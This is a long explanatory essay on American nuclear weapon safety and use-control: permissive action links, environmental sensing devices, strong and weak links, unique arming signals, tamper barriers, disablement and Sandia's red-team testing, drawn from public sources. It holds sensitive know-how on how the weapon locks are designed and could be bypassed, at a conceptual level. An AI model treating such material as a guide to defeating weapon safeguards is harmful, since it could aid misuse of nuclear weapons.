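Strong links also lock up after a wrong signal, according to the Department of Defense. A damaged circuit could produce a long run of different signals, and the lockup keeps the switch from responding if one of them happens to be right.

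### What the code may control

Agnew's memorandum shows how he meant the first switches to work, but the internal design of later PALs is still classified. In his 2004 slides, Bellovin considered four mechanisms they might use: encrypted timing information, interruption of the high-voltage supply, encrypted signal paths and encrypted computer code.

A weapon could store the firing times for its explosives in encrypted form, so that without the unlock code they would go off in the wrong sequence and the core would not compress properly. Bellovin found no published evidence for this and thought it would be very difficult. Designers already struggle to produce an even shock wave, and modern weapons have few timings to vary. A failed detonation could also spread radioactive material. He considered encrypting the timing of other steps in the nuclear reaction, but concluded that this might only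 reduce the yield or would still leave some chance of a nuclear detonation.

He had more evidence that PALs interrupt the high-voltage supply. He found hints in several sources that PALs, like the safety switches, keep electrical energy away from the detonators. He suggested that the first models used rotors like those in the cipher machines of the Second World War. These rotors are wired wheels that complete a circuit only when each one is in the right position. The technology was simple, reliable and well known to engineers in 1962.

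A rotor lock would contain its own secret, so someone who could examine the wheels might be able to work out the code. One of Bellovin's criteria for a good design is that an attacker cannot learn how to arm the weapon by taking the lock apart. A lock that compares the entered code with a stored copy doesn't meet this criterion, but a lock can meet it if the code is a key that decrypts something the weapon needs, because the key doesn't have to be stored in the weapon.

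This makes the other two possibilities appealing. In one, the code would decrypt the signal from the environmental sensors to a strong link. Bellovin thought this would require almost nothing extra in a design that already blocked the high voltage. In the other, the code would decrypt part of the program that runs the detonation sequence. That would give strong protection only if the sequence had to be complex, because otherwise an attacker might replace the program with a simpler one.

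Bellovin's suggestion that PALs control one of the strong links does not fit the older weapons. Documents in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) show that the strong link came out of a safety program Sandia began in 1968, years after the first PALs. In 1974 a Sandia vice president recommended adding strong and weak links to the B61-2, which appears on the declassified list with a Category D PAL. A 1979 plan to rebuild B61 bombs listed a Category D PAL and a strong link as separate items. This agrees with Stevens's account of separate hardware. The two functions could still be more closely connected in Category F, the newest and least documented type.

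Bellovin also looked for public-key cryptography, in which one key encrypts a message and a different key decrypts it, but found no sign of it in any PAL in service. Codes of six or twelve digits are too short for any known public-key system. Engineers built a public-key prototype in the late 1980s, but the government never deployed it.

The slides end by advising computer security specialists to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it". A lock works only if every way of using the weapon depends on the part that the lock blocks. This makes the arming circuit a better place for a lock than the cover of a socket. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual describes a lock on the delivery system, called a Positive Enable System, which requires a code before an intercontinental missile can be launched. Someone who removes the warhead does not have to get past that lock. Even a lock inside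 the warhead needs an enclosure that keeps an attacker from reaching the circuits around it.

### The pace of installation

Sandia developed better locks much faster than the military installed them. By late 1965 its engineers had finished their advanced use-control projects, and Stevens writes that they shelved the technology until a customer wanted it. Sandia disbanded the development team, and the group that had tested its designs for weaknesses began working on uses of the technology outside nuclear weapons.

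In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs. Bellovin mentions an apparent standoff that year between one country's army and air force over American nuclear weapons. Around this time, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons had no PALs, and the military needed about two more years to equip them. Some of these weapons may have had other protection, because Wiesner's plan had allowed custodians to keep the arming plugs for certain weapons in safes.

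The coded switches were still far from universal. Bellovin reports that in 1981 half of all PALs were mechanical combination locks. (He counts these locks as PALs, although the declassified list puts them under a separate heading.)

The planning papers in Sandia's B61-7 report help explain the delay. In 1975 the stockpile contained about sixty types and modifications of weapons, each with its own handling, testing and maintenance requirements. A new weapon started that year would not have entered service before 1980. Upgrading an old one could require returning it to the factory, which had limited capacity and was also building new weapons.

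In March 1979 the Defense Department approved a modernization program, subject to reviews of cost and feasibility. The program would rebuild four models of the B61 with Category D PALs and a way to disable the bomb on command, starting in fiscal 1983. The B28FI, a large strategic bomb, would also get a Category D PAL. Funding problems set that work back by about a year, and Sandia expected the Air Force to receive the first kits in April 1983.

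The Army's missiles took longer. The Department of Energy had proposed a control system with multiple codes for the Honest John and Nike Hercules, which still had combination locks, but the Army wanted different changes. The two commissioned a joint study, but the Army's staff did not respond to it until October 1980. In 1981, Sandia still could not say when an improved design would be ready.

The program left out three weapons with combination locks, which were among the oldest locks, because the weapons were due to leave service. The Army was going to replace the W33 and W48 artillery shells, and the W45 demolition munition was due for retirement. For a smaller demolition munition, the B54, the Department of Energy suggested a steel container with a multiple-code lock. The Defense Department objected that the container would make the weapon heavier, more complicated and less useful to soldiers.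 Sandia's coded switch was originally intended for demolition munitions, but two decades later those munitions still had mechanical locks.

The military therefore retired many of the old locks without upgrading them. By 1987, it had retired or replaced most of the Category A switches, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

More recent changes have focused on the equipment for managing codes. Sandia Lab News reported that a new Code Management System became operational for weapons in Europe on November 30, 2001. Together with a modification to the B61, it allowed custodians to change a bomb's codes in fully encrypted form. The B61-12, a rebuilt version of the bomb that entered production in 2021, has since replaced the older B61s in Europe. The lettered categories date from the Cold War, so they are a poor guide to the B61-12's electronics.

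## Sensors and safety switches that tell real use from accident

An environmental sensing device (ESD) responds to what is physically happening to the weapon. Unlike a coded switch, it doesn't need anyone to send it a code, so it still works if an attack destroys headquarters. American missile warheads received ESDs because of a safety study in January 1958, three years before Harold Agnew proposed the coded switch.

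### The 1958 warning

The study was about the W49, a warhead that Sandia was rushing to develop for the first American long-range missiles. Stevens, then a new project engineer, presented its electrical system to an Air Force group that reviewed the safety of nuclear weapon systems. The designers had considered several safety switches and dropped the last of them as unnecessary. They reasoned that the warhead was inert until it received two independent 28-volt signals, which the missile would send only after launch.

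The group added a standard paragraph to the findings, warning that anyone who knew the circuits could detonate the warhead at full yield with "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent". The same was true of every other warhead the group had examined, so the main protection was physical security. Sandia had assumed that the arming signals would come from the missile, but the warhead could not check where they came from.

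Robert Peurifoy, Stevens's supervisor, did not want to rely on guards. He had Stevens obtain a prototype inertial switch from a bomb program and put two of these switches in one of the arming lines to the firing set. An inertial switch contains a weight that moves under acceleration and closes a circuit. A rush program supplied the Air Force with conversion kits by August 1959.

The group had warned about sabotage, but Stevens writes that the switch was meant to prevent an unintentional act by friendly troops handling the warhead before they installed it. That was a real danger. John Foster, a director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, once saw a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently in an unauthorized test. But a Sandia report of the period listed the sensors among protections against deliberate acts, and Iklé recommended them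 against both accidents and deliberate acts. The switch would have been most effective against the technician, because the saboteur in the group's warning already knew the circuits and would probably have known about the switch too.

### The Army's objection

Sandia first planned for the switches to close when the atmosphere slowed the warhead during re-entry. The Army's Picatinny Arsenal was responsible for the Jupiter's adaption kit, which connected the warhead to the missile, sensed the missile's path and helped to arm the warhead. Captain Samuel Skemp, an Army project officer, argued that Sandia's switches might interfere with the kit at the most critical moment of the flight, and he doubted that they would improve safety.

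Safety devices sometimes kept weapons from working. Livermore designed a mechanical one in a hurry, and later tests on stockpiled weapons revealed a serious flaw. The metal parts had worked well in ordinary air during development, but in the oxygen-free interior of the weapon they became too stiff for the spring-wound motor to turn. The repairs were expensive, and Stevens recalls that the Navy was slow to forgive the mistake.

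Peurifoy, Stevens and their colleague Herman Mauney didn't have time for a long dispute with Picatinny, so they turned the switches around. A missile's acceleration at launch and its deceleration on re-entry push the weight in opposite directions, so the reversed switch responded to launch instead of re-entry. They also renamed the "trajectory sensing device" the "environmental sensing device", because the old name suggested arming rather than safety. The Air Force's study group endorsed the idea, but the Army never accepted that the devices were necessary.

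The redesign gave up some protection. A switch triggered by re-entry stays open for most of the flight, but one triggered by launch closes early. If the missile then goes off course, safety depends on the other parts of the arming chain.

### What an inertial switch measures

Sandia next developed a single inertial switch, the MC-1107, for use in most of the stockpile. It contained a piston in a cylinder. The piston could not travel far until air had flowed past it, so the switch responded to a change in velocity rather than a sudden jolt.

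A simplified model shows why. Suppose the moving part has mass m, and the air resists it with a force equal to c times its speed. If this resistance is strong enough to dominate the motion, then c × speed = m × acceleration. Adding up the motion over time gives:

distance moved = (m/c) × change in the missile's velocity

The switch closes when the distance reaches a set value. (A practical switch also needs something, such as a spring, to hold the weight against gravity. Otherwise it might slowly close while the warhead stood in storage.)

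In a made-up example, a crate falls five meters onto concrete, lands at about 10 meters per second and stops in five thousandths of a second. Its average deceleration is about 200 times the acceleration of gravity. A missile accelerates at only five times gravity, but after 20 seconds its velocity has changed by about 980 meters per second, roughly a hundred times as much as the crate's did on impact. A switch that responds to peak force and is sensitive enough to close for the missile would also close for the crate, while one that responds to velocity change can easily be set to close only for the missile.

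The margin is smaller in a violent accident. A warhead on an aircraft that hits a mountain at 250 meters per second undergoes about a quarter of the missile's velocity change. Designers can improve the test by adding conditions. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, sensors may check for a period of free fall, a particular pattern of acceleration, or certain temperatures and pressures, and these must occur in the right order and within set limits.

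Some weapons were delivered too gently for an inertial switch to tell real use from accident. For these, Carl Carlson of Sandia suggested replacing the sensor with a locked cap over the connector that carried signals into the warhead. The Army used such caps on the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles, and Sandia used one on a demolition munition.

### "Goofproofers" and the refits of 1959 to 1961

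In May 1959 Stevens took over coordinating a multimillion-dollar program to put safety devices, mainly ESDs, into all the warheads bound for Europe. Sandia added them to designs still in development and to weapons on the production line. For warheads already in service, it supplied kits for military crews to install in Europe.

Sandia's weapon designers resented the order to include the sensors. Some disliked having to explain to the military why a finished weapon needed a safety change. The nickname "goofproofers" made explaining harder because it implied that the people handling the weapons made mistakes, and someone bluntly told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel.

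When Stevens diagrammed the different weapons, he found that the project groups had followed different philosophies about where to place the sensors in their arming circuits, sometimes within the same group. A sensor protects only the path it interrupts, so the protection may have varied from one weapon to another.

The MC-1107 was also hard to make. Its piston had to be accurate to 20 millionths of an inch, and because weapons throughout the stockpile used the same design, a production problem could delay many of them at once. Stevens says a supplier saved the program with a method of coating the moving parts to control friction. He also credits the effort with a lasting invention, Willis Whitfield's clean room.

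Older bombs also needed sensors. The Strategic Air Command had begun keeping some on alert with their fissile capsules already in the mechanism that would insert them during flight. The Atomic Energy Commission learned of this only when the warm capsules caused reliability problems. In response, Sandia added environmental sensing devices (ESDs) to the mechanism's electrical circuits.

### A loose nut and a charred circuit board

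Sensors did not prevent every accident. In 1962 four Mark 28 bombs that had been on alert at an overseas base were found with their high-voltage safety switches in the armed position. Paul Souder of Sandia spent seven months tracing the cause. A loose nut inside the aircraft's junction box had connected an old, unused radar-heating circuit to an arming line, so the current bypassed the control box that was supposed to prevent accidental arming.

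The bombs' switches responded the same way to an arming signal and to ordinary power that had reached the wrong wire. Sandia's written principles already called for several components between the power source and the detonators, each responding to a different and independent condition. But it was hard to prove that the conditions would stay independent in a damaged weapon.

Military contractors tried to calculate the risk of failure by listing the ways a system could fail and assigning each a probability, and their totals were often extremely small. Stevens didn't trust these numbers, since nobody had enough accident data to support them. After a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, he led a new Sandia organization that looked for another approach.

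His staff tested the limits of calculation by analyzing an unclassified circuit with switches similar to those in early weapons. They described the circuit as the wiring of an imaginary electric stove and called the project HOTPOINT. The circuit had far too many possible failure paths for even Sandia's fastest scientific computer to examine.

Physical tests were more alarming. Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia's engineers heated the plastics that insulated wires and surrounded circuit boards. Within a certain range of temperatures and heating times, charring caused short circuits in every combination of board and surrounding plastic they tested. A fire could therefore create connections that did not appear on any circuit diagram. In another test, a large current damaged a board from the W72, the warhead for the Walleye glide bomb, and formed unintended conducting paths. Production of the warhead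 had just begun. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop it and recall the first few units, and engineers then added fuses.

Harold Smith, a consultant to the Air Force, later disputed that damaged circuits were so unpredictable. He argued that a burning weapon would have many shorts to ground and would stop working. Stevens calls this view "incredibly naïve". Smith may have been right about most fires, but a one-in-a-million safety standard also has to cover rare exceptions. Souder's loose nut had caused a short that armed the switches instead of disabling them.

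### Strong links and weak links

By mid-1969 Sandia's engineers had found a way to avoid tracing every possible fault. Their design placed strong links in a barrier and a weak link inside it, an arrangement that modern weapons still use. They called the space inside the barrier the exclusion region. They could assume that any wire outside this region might carry any voltage, and had to show only that the barrier and its strong links would hold until the weak link had failed.

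A capacitor in the firing set that stops working above a known temperature can serve as the weak link. It sits close to the strong links so that an accident affects them all in a similar way. Suppose the weak link always fails by 300°C and the strong links always hold until 600°C (these figures are invented). If the parts heat up together, the weapon will become inoperable before the strong links fail, so the designers don't need to predict how quickly a fire will spread.

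This made safety easier to test. Stevens wanted engineers to be able to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave, and invite skeptics to prove them wrong. The case for safety would then rest on demonstrated behavior rather than calculated probabilities.

In 1977 the Livermore laboratory blamed the design for the high cost of the B77, a new bomb that the government canceled that December. Later reviews attributed the cost to the many new technologies throughout the weapon. Livermore also began designing its own safety device. The first version used an electronic logic circuit, which reviewers considered weak because a single event could bypass it. Stevens took part in this rivalry, so his account may favor Sandia, but Livermore did move to a mechanical design operated by a unique signal.

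*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) attributes the modern approach to lessons from more than sixty years of accidents, incidents and tests. The parts are still largely mechanical. In 2013, Sandia Lab News reported that a factory in Kansas City had built its 1,000th strong link for the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead. Workers assemble the tiny parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

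### A signal that can be public

A strong link must close when the crew wants it to, but not when a damaged wire happens to carry power, so it responds to a pattern rather than a steady voltage. Hoover's *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* describes the pattern's purpose as unambiguously communicating an intent to detonate, in a form that normal conditions and a wide range of accidents are unlikely to imitate.

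The version Bellovin describes has 24 bits, each either event A or event B, so there are 2^24 possible patterns, or about 16.8 million. A fault that produced As and Bs at random would have a one-in-16.8-million chance of producing the correct pattern in its first 24 events.

The switch locks up after one wrong bit. Without the lockup, a fault that produced a thousand random events a second would generate the right pattern in less than five hours on average. A switch that allows several attempts needs a longer pattern. One American strong link of this kind uses 47 events, which gives about 140 trillion possible patterns.

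However, accidents do not necessarily produce random patterns. A damaged circuit might produce A 90 percent of the time. It would then have an 8 percent chance of producing 24 As in a row, so that would be a terrible choice of signal. A pattern with twelve As and twelve Bs is much better. If the fault produces A with probability p, its chance of producing this pattern is:

p^12 × (1 − p)^12

This probability is largest when p is one half, where it equals one in 16.8 million. For the fault that favors A, it is about one in 3.5 trillion. A balanced pattern therefore caps the danger from any fault of this type, however biased. Designers must also avoid regular alternation, because a repeating electrical signal could produce ABABAB, so they also balance the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB.

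This protection works even if the pattern is public, because publishing it does not make a fire or short circuit any more likely to produce it. *CM-458/U Signal Comparator*, a Sandia report on test equipment, explains that the aircraft sends the pattern from the cockpit to the weapon and that the signal generator has to be checked. If the pattern were secret, the test equipment and the technicians' manuals would need protection too, which would complicate maintenance.

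Designers do have to control where copies of the pattern are stored. If a memory device near the weapon holds the complete signal, a single fault might release all 24 events in the right order, and the calculation above would no longer apply. In *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, Cooper discusses systems that store the signal in an intermediate memory and send a different pattern back to confirm its status. He considers this acceptable if engineers do it properly, but warns that misuse could create "a false sense of complacency".

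### When each switch should close

Sandia kept its safety switches separate from its coded switches because the two have to close at different times. If a combined switch closed as soon as a valid order arrived, the weapon would lose its accident protection before takeoff, just as crews were hurrying and aircraft engines were starting. If it stayed open until the bomb was falling, the crew might not discover a wrong code until it was too late to get another.

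A combined switch would also have needed a signal that was both secret and statistically unusual. Unlock codes have to change when someone leaks them or a custodian leaves, and an arbitrary new code might be a pattern that a fault could easily produce. A safety signal can stay the same for decades, which gives engineers time to study it.

Separate switches provide some overlapping protection. A locked coded switch helps in an accident, but safety engineers can't count on it once the crew has entered the code. An open strong link would delay a thief, but anyone can learn the signal that closes it.

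### The B61-5 on the F-4

The B61-5 bomb, which reached production in late 1977, was the first weapon with most of the new safety features. One of the aircraft that would carry it was the F-4, an older fighter-bomber that lacked the equipment to send the unique signal in flight. The Air Force had anticipated this and had required Sandia to put a switch on the outside of the bomb that bypassed the strong link for intent, one of the bomb's two main safety devices.

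Under the Air Force's proposed rules, crews would set the bypass when they loaded the bomb onto an alert aircraft and leave it set for the entire alert. Sandia objected in December 1977. The strong link protected the bomb against stray voltages from the aircraft, and F-4s had experienced at least five such faults in the previous four years. One of them had operated a safety component in a bomb.

Stevens proposed that the loading crew send the unique signal from the ground when they entered the unlock code, which he understood they would do as late as practical. His director, Leon Smith, suggested waiting until the last opportunity before takeoff to set the bypass.

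| Option | Protection from the intent strong link during alert | Protection from it in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sends the signal in flight (impossible on the F-4) | Yes | Until the crew sends the signal |
| Ground crew sends the signal when it enters the unlock code | Yes | No |
| Crew sets the bypass just before takeoff | Yes | No |
| Crew sets the bypass at loading (the Air Force's choice) | No | No |

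An alert could last a long time, while a flight would happen only in a war or an emergency. The Air Force's choice therefore removed the protection when an accident was most likely to matter. In the earlier example of two switches in series, which used invented figures, bypassing one switch would raise the chance of an accidental failure from one in a million to one in a thousand.

Sandia's objection offended the Department of Energy's headquarters, which told the laboratory to send future comments through a regional office that had already approved the interim rules. At Stevens's suggestion, the department then arranged a review at an air base in West Germany, and the reviewers recommended approving the rules. Smith wrote that setting the bypass at loading was not essential for the aircraft to take off on time. Sandia did not take the dispute higher, partly because the F-4 would soon stop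 flying this mission.

The bomb's coded switch was a separate device, so the bypass did not unlock it. During the alert, the bomb could therefore keep its full protection against a pilot without a code but have less protection against a fault in the aircraft's wiring.

### Launches that nobody ordered

An acceleration sensor can distinguish a launch from a dropped crate, but not an authorized launch from an unauthorized one. Both produce the same acceleration. The unique signal does not settle the question either, because it establishes only that someone acted deliberately. (A location check on an AI chip would have a similar limit, since it could establish where the chip was but not whether its user had permission.)

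Army analysts had found that many failures in practice launches of an earlier Pershing missile came from human errors during the countdown. The Army therefore wanted Pershing II crews on routine alert to be able to practice the countdown until one second before launch, with the missile's motor igniters installed and a real warhead on top. If a mistake had carried the countdown through that last second, the warhead would have gone through a real launch.

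Since 1960 American safety rules have required positive measures against deliberate unauthorized launch as well as against accidents. If a warhead had a PAL, officials tended to treat such a launch as mainly the Defense Department's concern, because the lock was supposed to prevent a nuclear detonation even if the missile was launched. Weapons without PALs, mostly on bombers and ballistic missiles, needed a special analysis of whether other measures would prevent the launch itself.

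## How the locks resist tampering

A thief who has a weapon but no unlock code may open the case to get around the lock. Wiesner acknowledged in the memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) that the first locks offered limited protection against this, and recommended research on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

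Over the next two decades, American engineers worked on several layers of protection. They buried the lock deep in the weapon, surrounded it with a barrier that senses intrusion, and gave the weapon a way to disable itself. They also seem to have tried to keep the vital secret out of the device. Published sources explain what these layers are for much better than how they work.

### Burying the lock

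The earliest protection was to put the decoder in a part of the weapon that was hard to reach. To bypass Harold Agnew's 1961 design, someone would have to take the weapon apart and reassemble it in working order. Bellovin reports that some early PALs also had false markings to mislead people who did not have the manual. These markings are weak protection against insiders, since the technicians who maintain a weapon need the manual.

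The first locks were also added to finished weapons, wherever engineers could fit them. Wiesner wanted future weapons to have an improved electronic lock built into their electronics, so that the option of using one would always exist. The political scientist Dan Caldwell wrote in 1987 that designers had recognized the weakness of locks attached to existing circuitry and had buried later ones deep inside the weapon.

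The deepest place for a lock is the assembly of explosive and fissile material. After a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, in January 1966, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller called for a mechanical feature inside the weapon to make a nuclear explosion in an accident less likely. That December, Marvin Martin of Livermore proposed one for the explosive assembly. It would have served both safety and use control.

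In March 1967 Jack Howard, a Sandia executive who had recently returned from a senior nuclear post at the Pentagon, wrote to Teller to urge caution about Livermore's proposal, which went against Sandia's policy of keeping the two functions apart. More than thirty years later, Stevens thought the letter was still relevant. John Foster, the former Livermore director, was not persuaded, and he repeated his preference for mechanical devices in a 1997 speech at Sandia. Combining the two functions has drawbacks, but a block at the center of the weapon is attractive because it is so hard to reach.

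### Sensing an intrusion

Burying a lock slows an intruder, but a patient one with good tools may still reach it, so the next layer is a barrier that reacts to being breached. Bellovin lists a "tamper-resistant skin" among the features of modern weapons and suggests that it is what prevents bypass attempts. According to Caldwell, designers enclosed either the PAL or the entire weapon in such a skin, and penetrating it automatically causes irreparable damage that leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

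The safety barrier that the strong links guard keeps out stray electrical energy and can be entirely passive, but a tamper barrier has to detect what a person is doing and respond before they reach the parts it protects.

A sensor that must detect intrusion during decades of storage also needs a lasting source of power. In *Radioisotopic Thermoelectric Generator (RTG) Surveillance*, a lecture from Los Alamos, Mulford (2016) reports that inspectors examine small plutonium generators as part of the upkeep of nuclear weapons. These generators turn the heat of decaying plutonium-238 into electricity. The isotope has a half-life of 87.7 years, so after 30 years it still gives off about 79 percent of its original heat. Some popular accounts say that such generators power the locks, but Mulford does not connect them to PALs, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

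### Keeping the secret elsewhere

An intruder who gets through the barrier could find the unlocking code if the lock contains it. Bellovin thinks a good design should avoid storing the code there. If several weapons share a code and one of them holds a readable copy, capturing that weapon could compromise the rest.

He drew this principle partly from Sandia's publications on strong links. Sandia's engineers analyzed each safety device as a self-contained module that could do its job whatever the rest of the weapon did. Computer security has a similar concept, the trusted computing base, which is the part of a system that must work correctly for the whole to be secure. People can examine it thoroughly if it is small.

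Even when the code is kept out of the weapon, the barrier still has to protect the parts that the lock controls, because an intruder might find a way to operate them without the code. But the barrier no longer has to protect a secret that could open other weapons. Whether American PALs fully meet this standard is not public.

### From demolition charges to disablement

Armies have long disabled their own guns to keep an enemy from using them. Stevens writes that by 1960 the United States was applying the same idea to nuclear weapons. In 1961 a Defense Department agency drafted a manual called *Emergency Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*. If capture seemed imminent, troops were to detonate explosive charges they had fastened to the skin of every weapon at the site. As a last resort, they could burn the weapons with liquid fuel.

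This would have kept an enemy from capturing a usable weapon, but with a serious risk of spreading plutonium. A weapon's own explosive can go off without causing a nuclear explosion and still turn the plutonium into a fine dust that people can inhale. Fire can also disperse plutonium. The Department of Defense says burning jet fuel can do this, so some modern weapons have a fire-resistant barrier around the core.

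The government had already estimated the danger in 1958, when a joint board of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department limited how much plutonium a group of weapons in open storage could contain. The board set the limit so that if the explosive in all the weapons detonated at once, a person 600 meters away, about the distance to a typical site's fence, would receive an expected dose of no more than 15 rem, based on exposure of the lungs. American and British scientists tested the board's assumptions in Nevada in 1963, using grids of particle detectors held up by balloons, and saw no reason to change the limit.

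Troops following the 1961 manual would have caused this worst case on purpose. They might also have been closer than 600 meters, in the middle of a battle, with allied civilians living nearby. The Palomares accident gives some idea of the cleanup. The explosive in two of the four bombs went off when they hit the ground, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of slightly contaminated soil and vegetation.

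Destroying many weapons at once created another problem. A 1960 Los Alamos study found that with certain bomb designs, an explosion in one weapon could affect others nearby. The laboratory called this the POPCORN phenomenon, and Stevens describes it as a nuclear detonation concern. After the Army raised questions in 1964 about destroying all the weapons at a storage site, Sandia offered to develop a system that would fire the charges at intervals. Nobody accepted the offer, but Sandia kept working on the system until it had prototypes to evaluate.

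A few years later, Stevens toured weapon sites in Europe with Carl Walske, the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear matters. Walske had apparently required the services to be able to destroy every weapon at a site promptly on command. Stevens watched troops rehearse this at each stop. He admired their efficiency, but on reflection was astonished at the collateral damage that actually destroying the weapons would cause.

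Wiesner's 1962 plan included a gentler method, which was to keep arming plugs in self-destructing safes. Destroying the plug would leave the weapon without a part it needed, but would not scatter the plutonium. Later disablement systems apply the same principle to parts inside the weapon.

Donald Cotter, who had promoted the first PALs at Sandia, wrote in 1987 that designers had both violent and nonviolent methods for making a warhead permanently unusable. A custodian can disable some weapons by command, while others disable themselves automatically if someone tampers with them or, with a limited-try lockout, enters too many wrong codes. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in a book published the same year that a weapon disabled by tampering or wrong codes had to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly.

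| Method | What triggers it | Effect on the weapon | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive charges on the skin | Troops, before an expected capture | Destroys it | Scatters plutonium; endangers people and other weapons nearby |
| Fuel fire | Troops, as a last resort | Burns it | Can scatter plutonium |
| Nonviolent command disablement | A custodian | Makes a vital part unusable | Someone has to act in time; the plutonium remains |
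| Nonviolent disablement on intrusion | A sensor | Makes a vital part unusable | False alarms; the plutonium remains |

Command disablement works only if the custodians recognize the threat, decide that they are about to lose the weapon, and act before they are overpowered. Commanders may hesitate, because an order given too early would disable weapons that they might still need. An automatic response works even if the custodians are dead or have joined the thieves.

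However, an automatic response can go off by mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 5,000 weapons and each one's sensor gives a false alarm once in a thousand years. False alarms would disable an average of five weapons a year, or 150 over three decades. If one real theft occurred in that time, there would be 150 false alarms for one true one. Each disabled weapon would also need space in a factory that had to build and repair others.

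Designers could reduce the losses by making the sensors less sensitive or by requiring two of them to agree. Either change would also make the weapon more likely to miss a real intruder. (A tamper response in an AI chip would involve the same tradeoff.) False alarms matter even more in a war, when nearby explosions might shake many weapons at once. A feature meant to prevent unauthorized use would then prevent authorized use, violating the "always" half of the always/never rule.

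Disablement also does not have to be permanent to be useful. Stevens defines command disablement as making one or more parts of a weapon inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". Disablement that would stop a few soldiers might not stop a government with its own weapons laboratory. The captors would also still have the fissile material, so the guards would still have to recover the weapon. Disablement mainly gives them more time to do so.

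### Sandia's black hats

Wiesner's request for self-destructing weapons led to a project called the permissive arming and protection system. Livermore did the early work, and in 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission moved the project to Sandia. Many of Sandia's engineers were free for research because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and the Defense Department was ordering few new designs. Advanced development, which had use control as one of its main subjects, grew from perhaps 10 or 15 percent of Sandia's research and development to more than 40 percent.

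Sandia normally designed a part to meet a specification and then tested whether it did. Stevens writes that use control had no performance specification, because nobody had defined the threats or the proper responses to them. The engineers therefore needed another way to decide whether a design was good enough.

Designers tested protective devices through adversary simulation, which they called "blackhatting". The designer was the white hat, and someone else, the black hat, tried to defeat the device by analysis or experiment. The idea had started in Sandia's radar development department, where people spoke of a "loyal opposition".

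Donald Wilkes invented the first coded switch. His supervisor, Robert Stromberg, recalled that Sandia sent a prototype to a National Security Agency facility in Washington for testing, where specialists tried for about two weeks to discover its code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in Wilkes's division at Sandia, was not satisfied with this result. After what Stevens calls some highly imaginative experiments, Kane found a way to recover the code.

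Sandia had assumed that a black hat should be independent of the designer. The agency's specialists were far more independent than Kane, who worked alongside the inventor, but Stevens concluded that deep knowledge of the technology, in this case small electromechanical switches, might matter more than independence. Wilkes himself later became a black hat, looking for weaknesses in the more advanced systems.

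Sandia tried to find both knowledgeable and independent people to attack its designs. Kane went on attacking the electromechanical designs for the next generation of switches, while Chuck Gross, an electronics specialist, attacked the electronic ones. Sandia also hired two outside organizations, the Stanford Research Institute and a young local company called Braddock, Dunn and McDonald, under contracts that ran from July 1963 to November 1965. Managers hoped the outsiders would notice things that longtime nuclear weapons specialists would miss.

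Sandia also set up a "Counter-Effort" division and borrowed Kane and another engineer, Horace Poteet, to teach its members. Under Gustavus Simmons, attacking the protective systems became a regular part of the laboratory's work. The advanced projects ended in late 1965, but testing either continued or later resumed. Stevens's chart of the specialists involved covers 1961 to 1981 and includes code-named experiments with participants from several organizations.

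Most of his account comes from a review of blackhatting that he wrote in November 1981, when he was preparing to take charge of the division that tested PALs. He had not worked on the early tests himself, but the basic story is credible, partly because it includes the unflattering fact that one of the laboratory's own engineers beat its first coded switch.

Stein and Feaver write that by 1964 engineers had shown that a weapon could make itself unusable when tampered with, and that Category D and F PALs later used a perfected version of this technique.

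### Claims that nobody can bypass them

The most famous description of a PAL's strength is a joke that bypassing one should be about as hard as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Bellovin opened his slides with the line, which comes from a 1989 chapter on PALs by Caldwell and the physicist Peter Zimmerman, who attributed it to an unnamed weapons designer. The joke describes a goal for designers, and the goal is to make bypassing very hard, so people are wrong to quote it, as they sometimes do, as evidence that bypassing a PAL is impossible.

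Stein and Feaver made a much stronger claim in 1987. They reported a then-current belief that someone with a weapon of the newer type, a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. They did not say who believed this or what tests supported it. Admiral Gerald Miller had been more cautious in 1976, when he told Congress that the PAL program's purpose was to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation. His wording implies that some risk would remain.

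Bellovin concludes that bypassing early PALs was "possible, though difficult", but that bypassing the newest, Category F, does not appear to be possible. His view of the early locks agrees with Caldwell's account of why designers buried the later ones, and with Wiesner's warning to Kennedy. His view of Category F is based on the absence of any public sign of a weakness, and he qualifies it by saying he hopes the locks "work as advertised".

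The lack of a publicly known bypass is weaker evidence of security for a PAL than it would be for an ordinary lock. Hobbyists and criminals can buy a commercial lock, take it apart and publish what they find. Only a small group of cleared people can take apart a PAL, and the government classifies any flaws they find.

Even a person who could read the whole secret test record would have to interpret it carefully. Suppose that ten teams attacked a lock and all of them failed. If each team had a chance p of succeeding and the teams were independent, the chance of ten failures would be:

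(1 − p)^10

If each team had a one in four chance of success, the chance that all ten would fail is about 6 percent. Ten failures would therefore be fairly good evidence that teams like these would succeed less than a quarter of the time, but they would not show that the chance of success was close to zero. The next team might also have more time, better tools or a new idea. Once someone found a method, it might work on every weapon with the same lock.

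For example, the National Security Agency spent two weeks trying to defeat the first coded switch and failed. Kane then succeeded, which showed that the agency's codebreakers had not tried the right approach. If Sandia had stopped testing after the agency's attempt, its records would have described a switch that some of the country's best codebreakers could not defeat.

Test records are most convincing when they include failures and the changes that followed. They can show that a team with certain skills and a certain amount of time could not defeat a particular version of a device, and whether designers fixed the weaknesses that earlier teams found. An outsider can see that the United States took this testing seriously enough to pay for outside attackers, but usually can't see the results.

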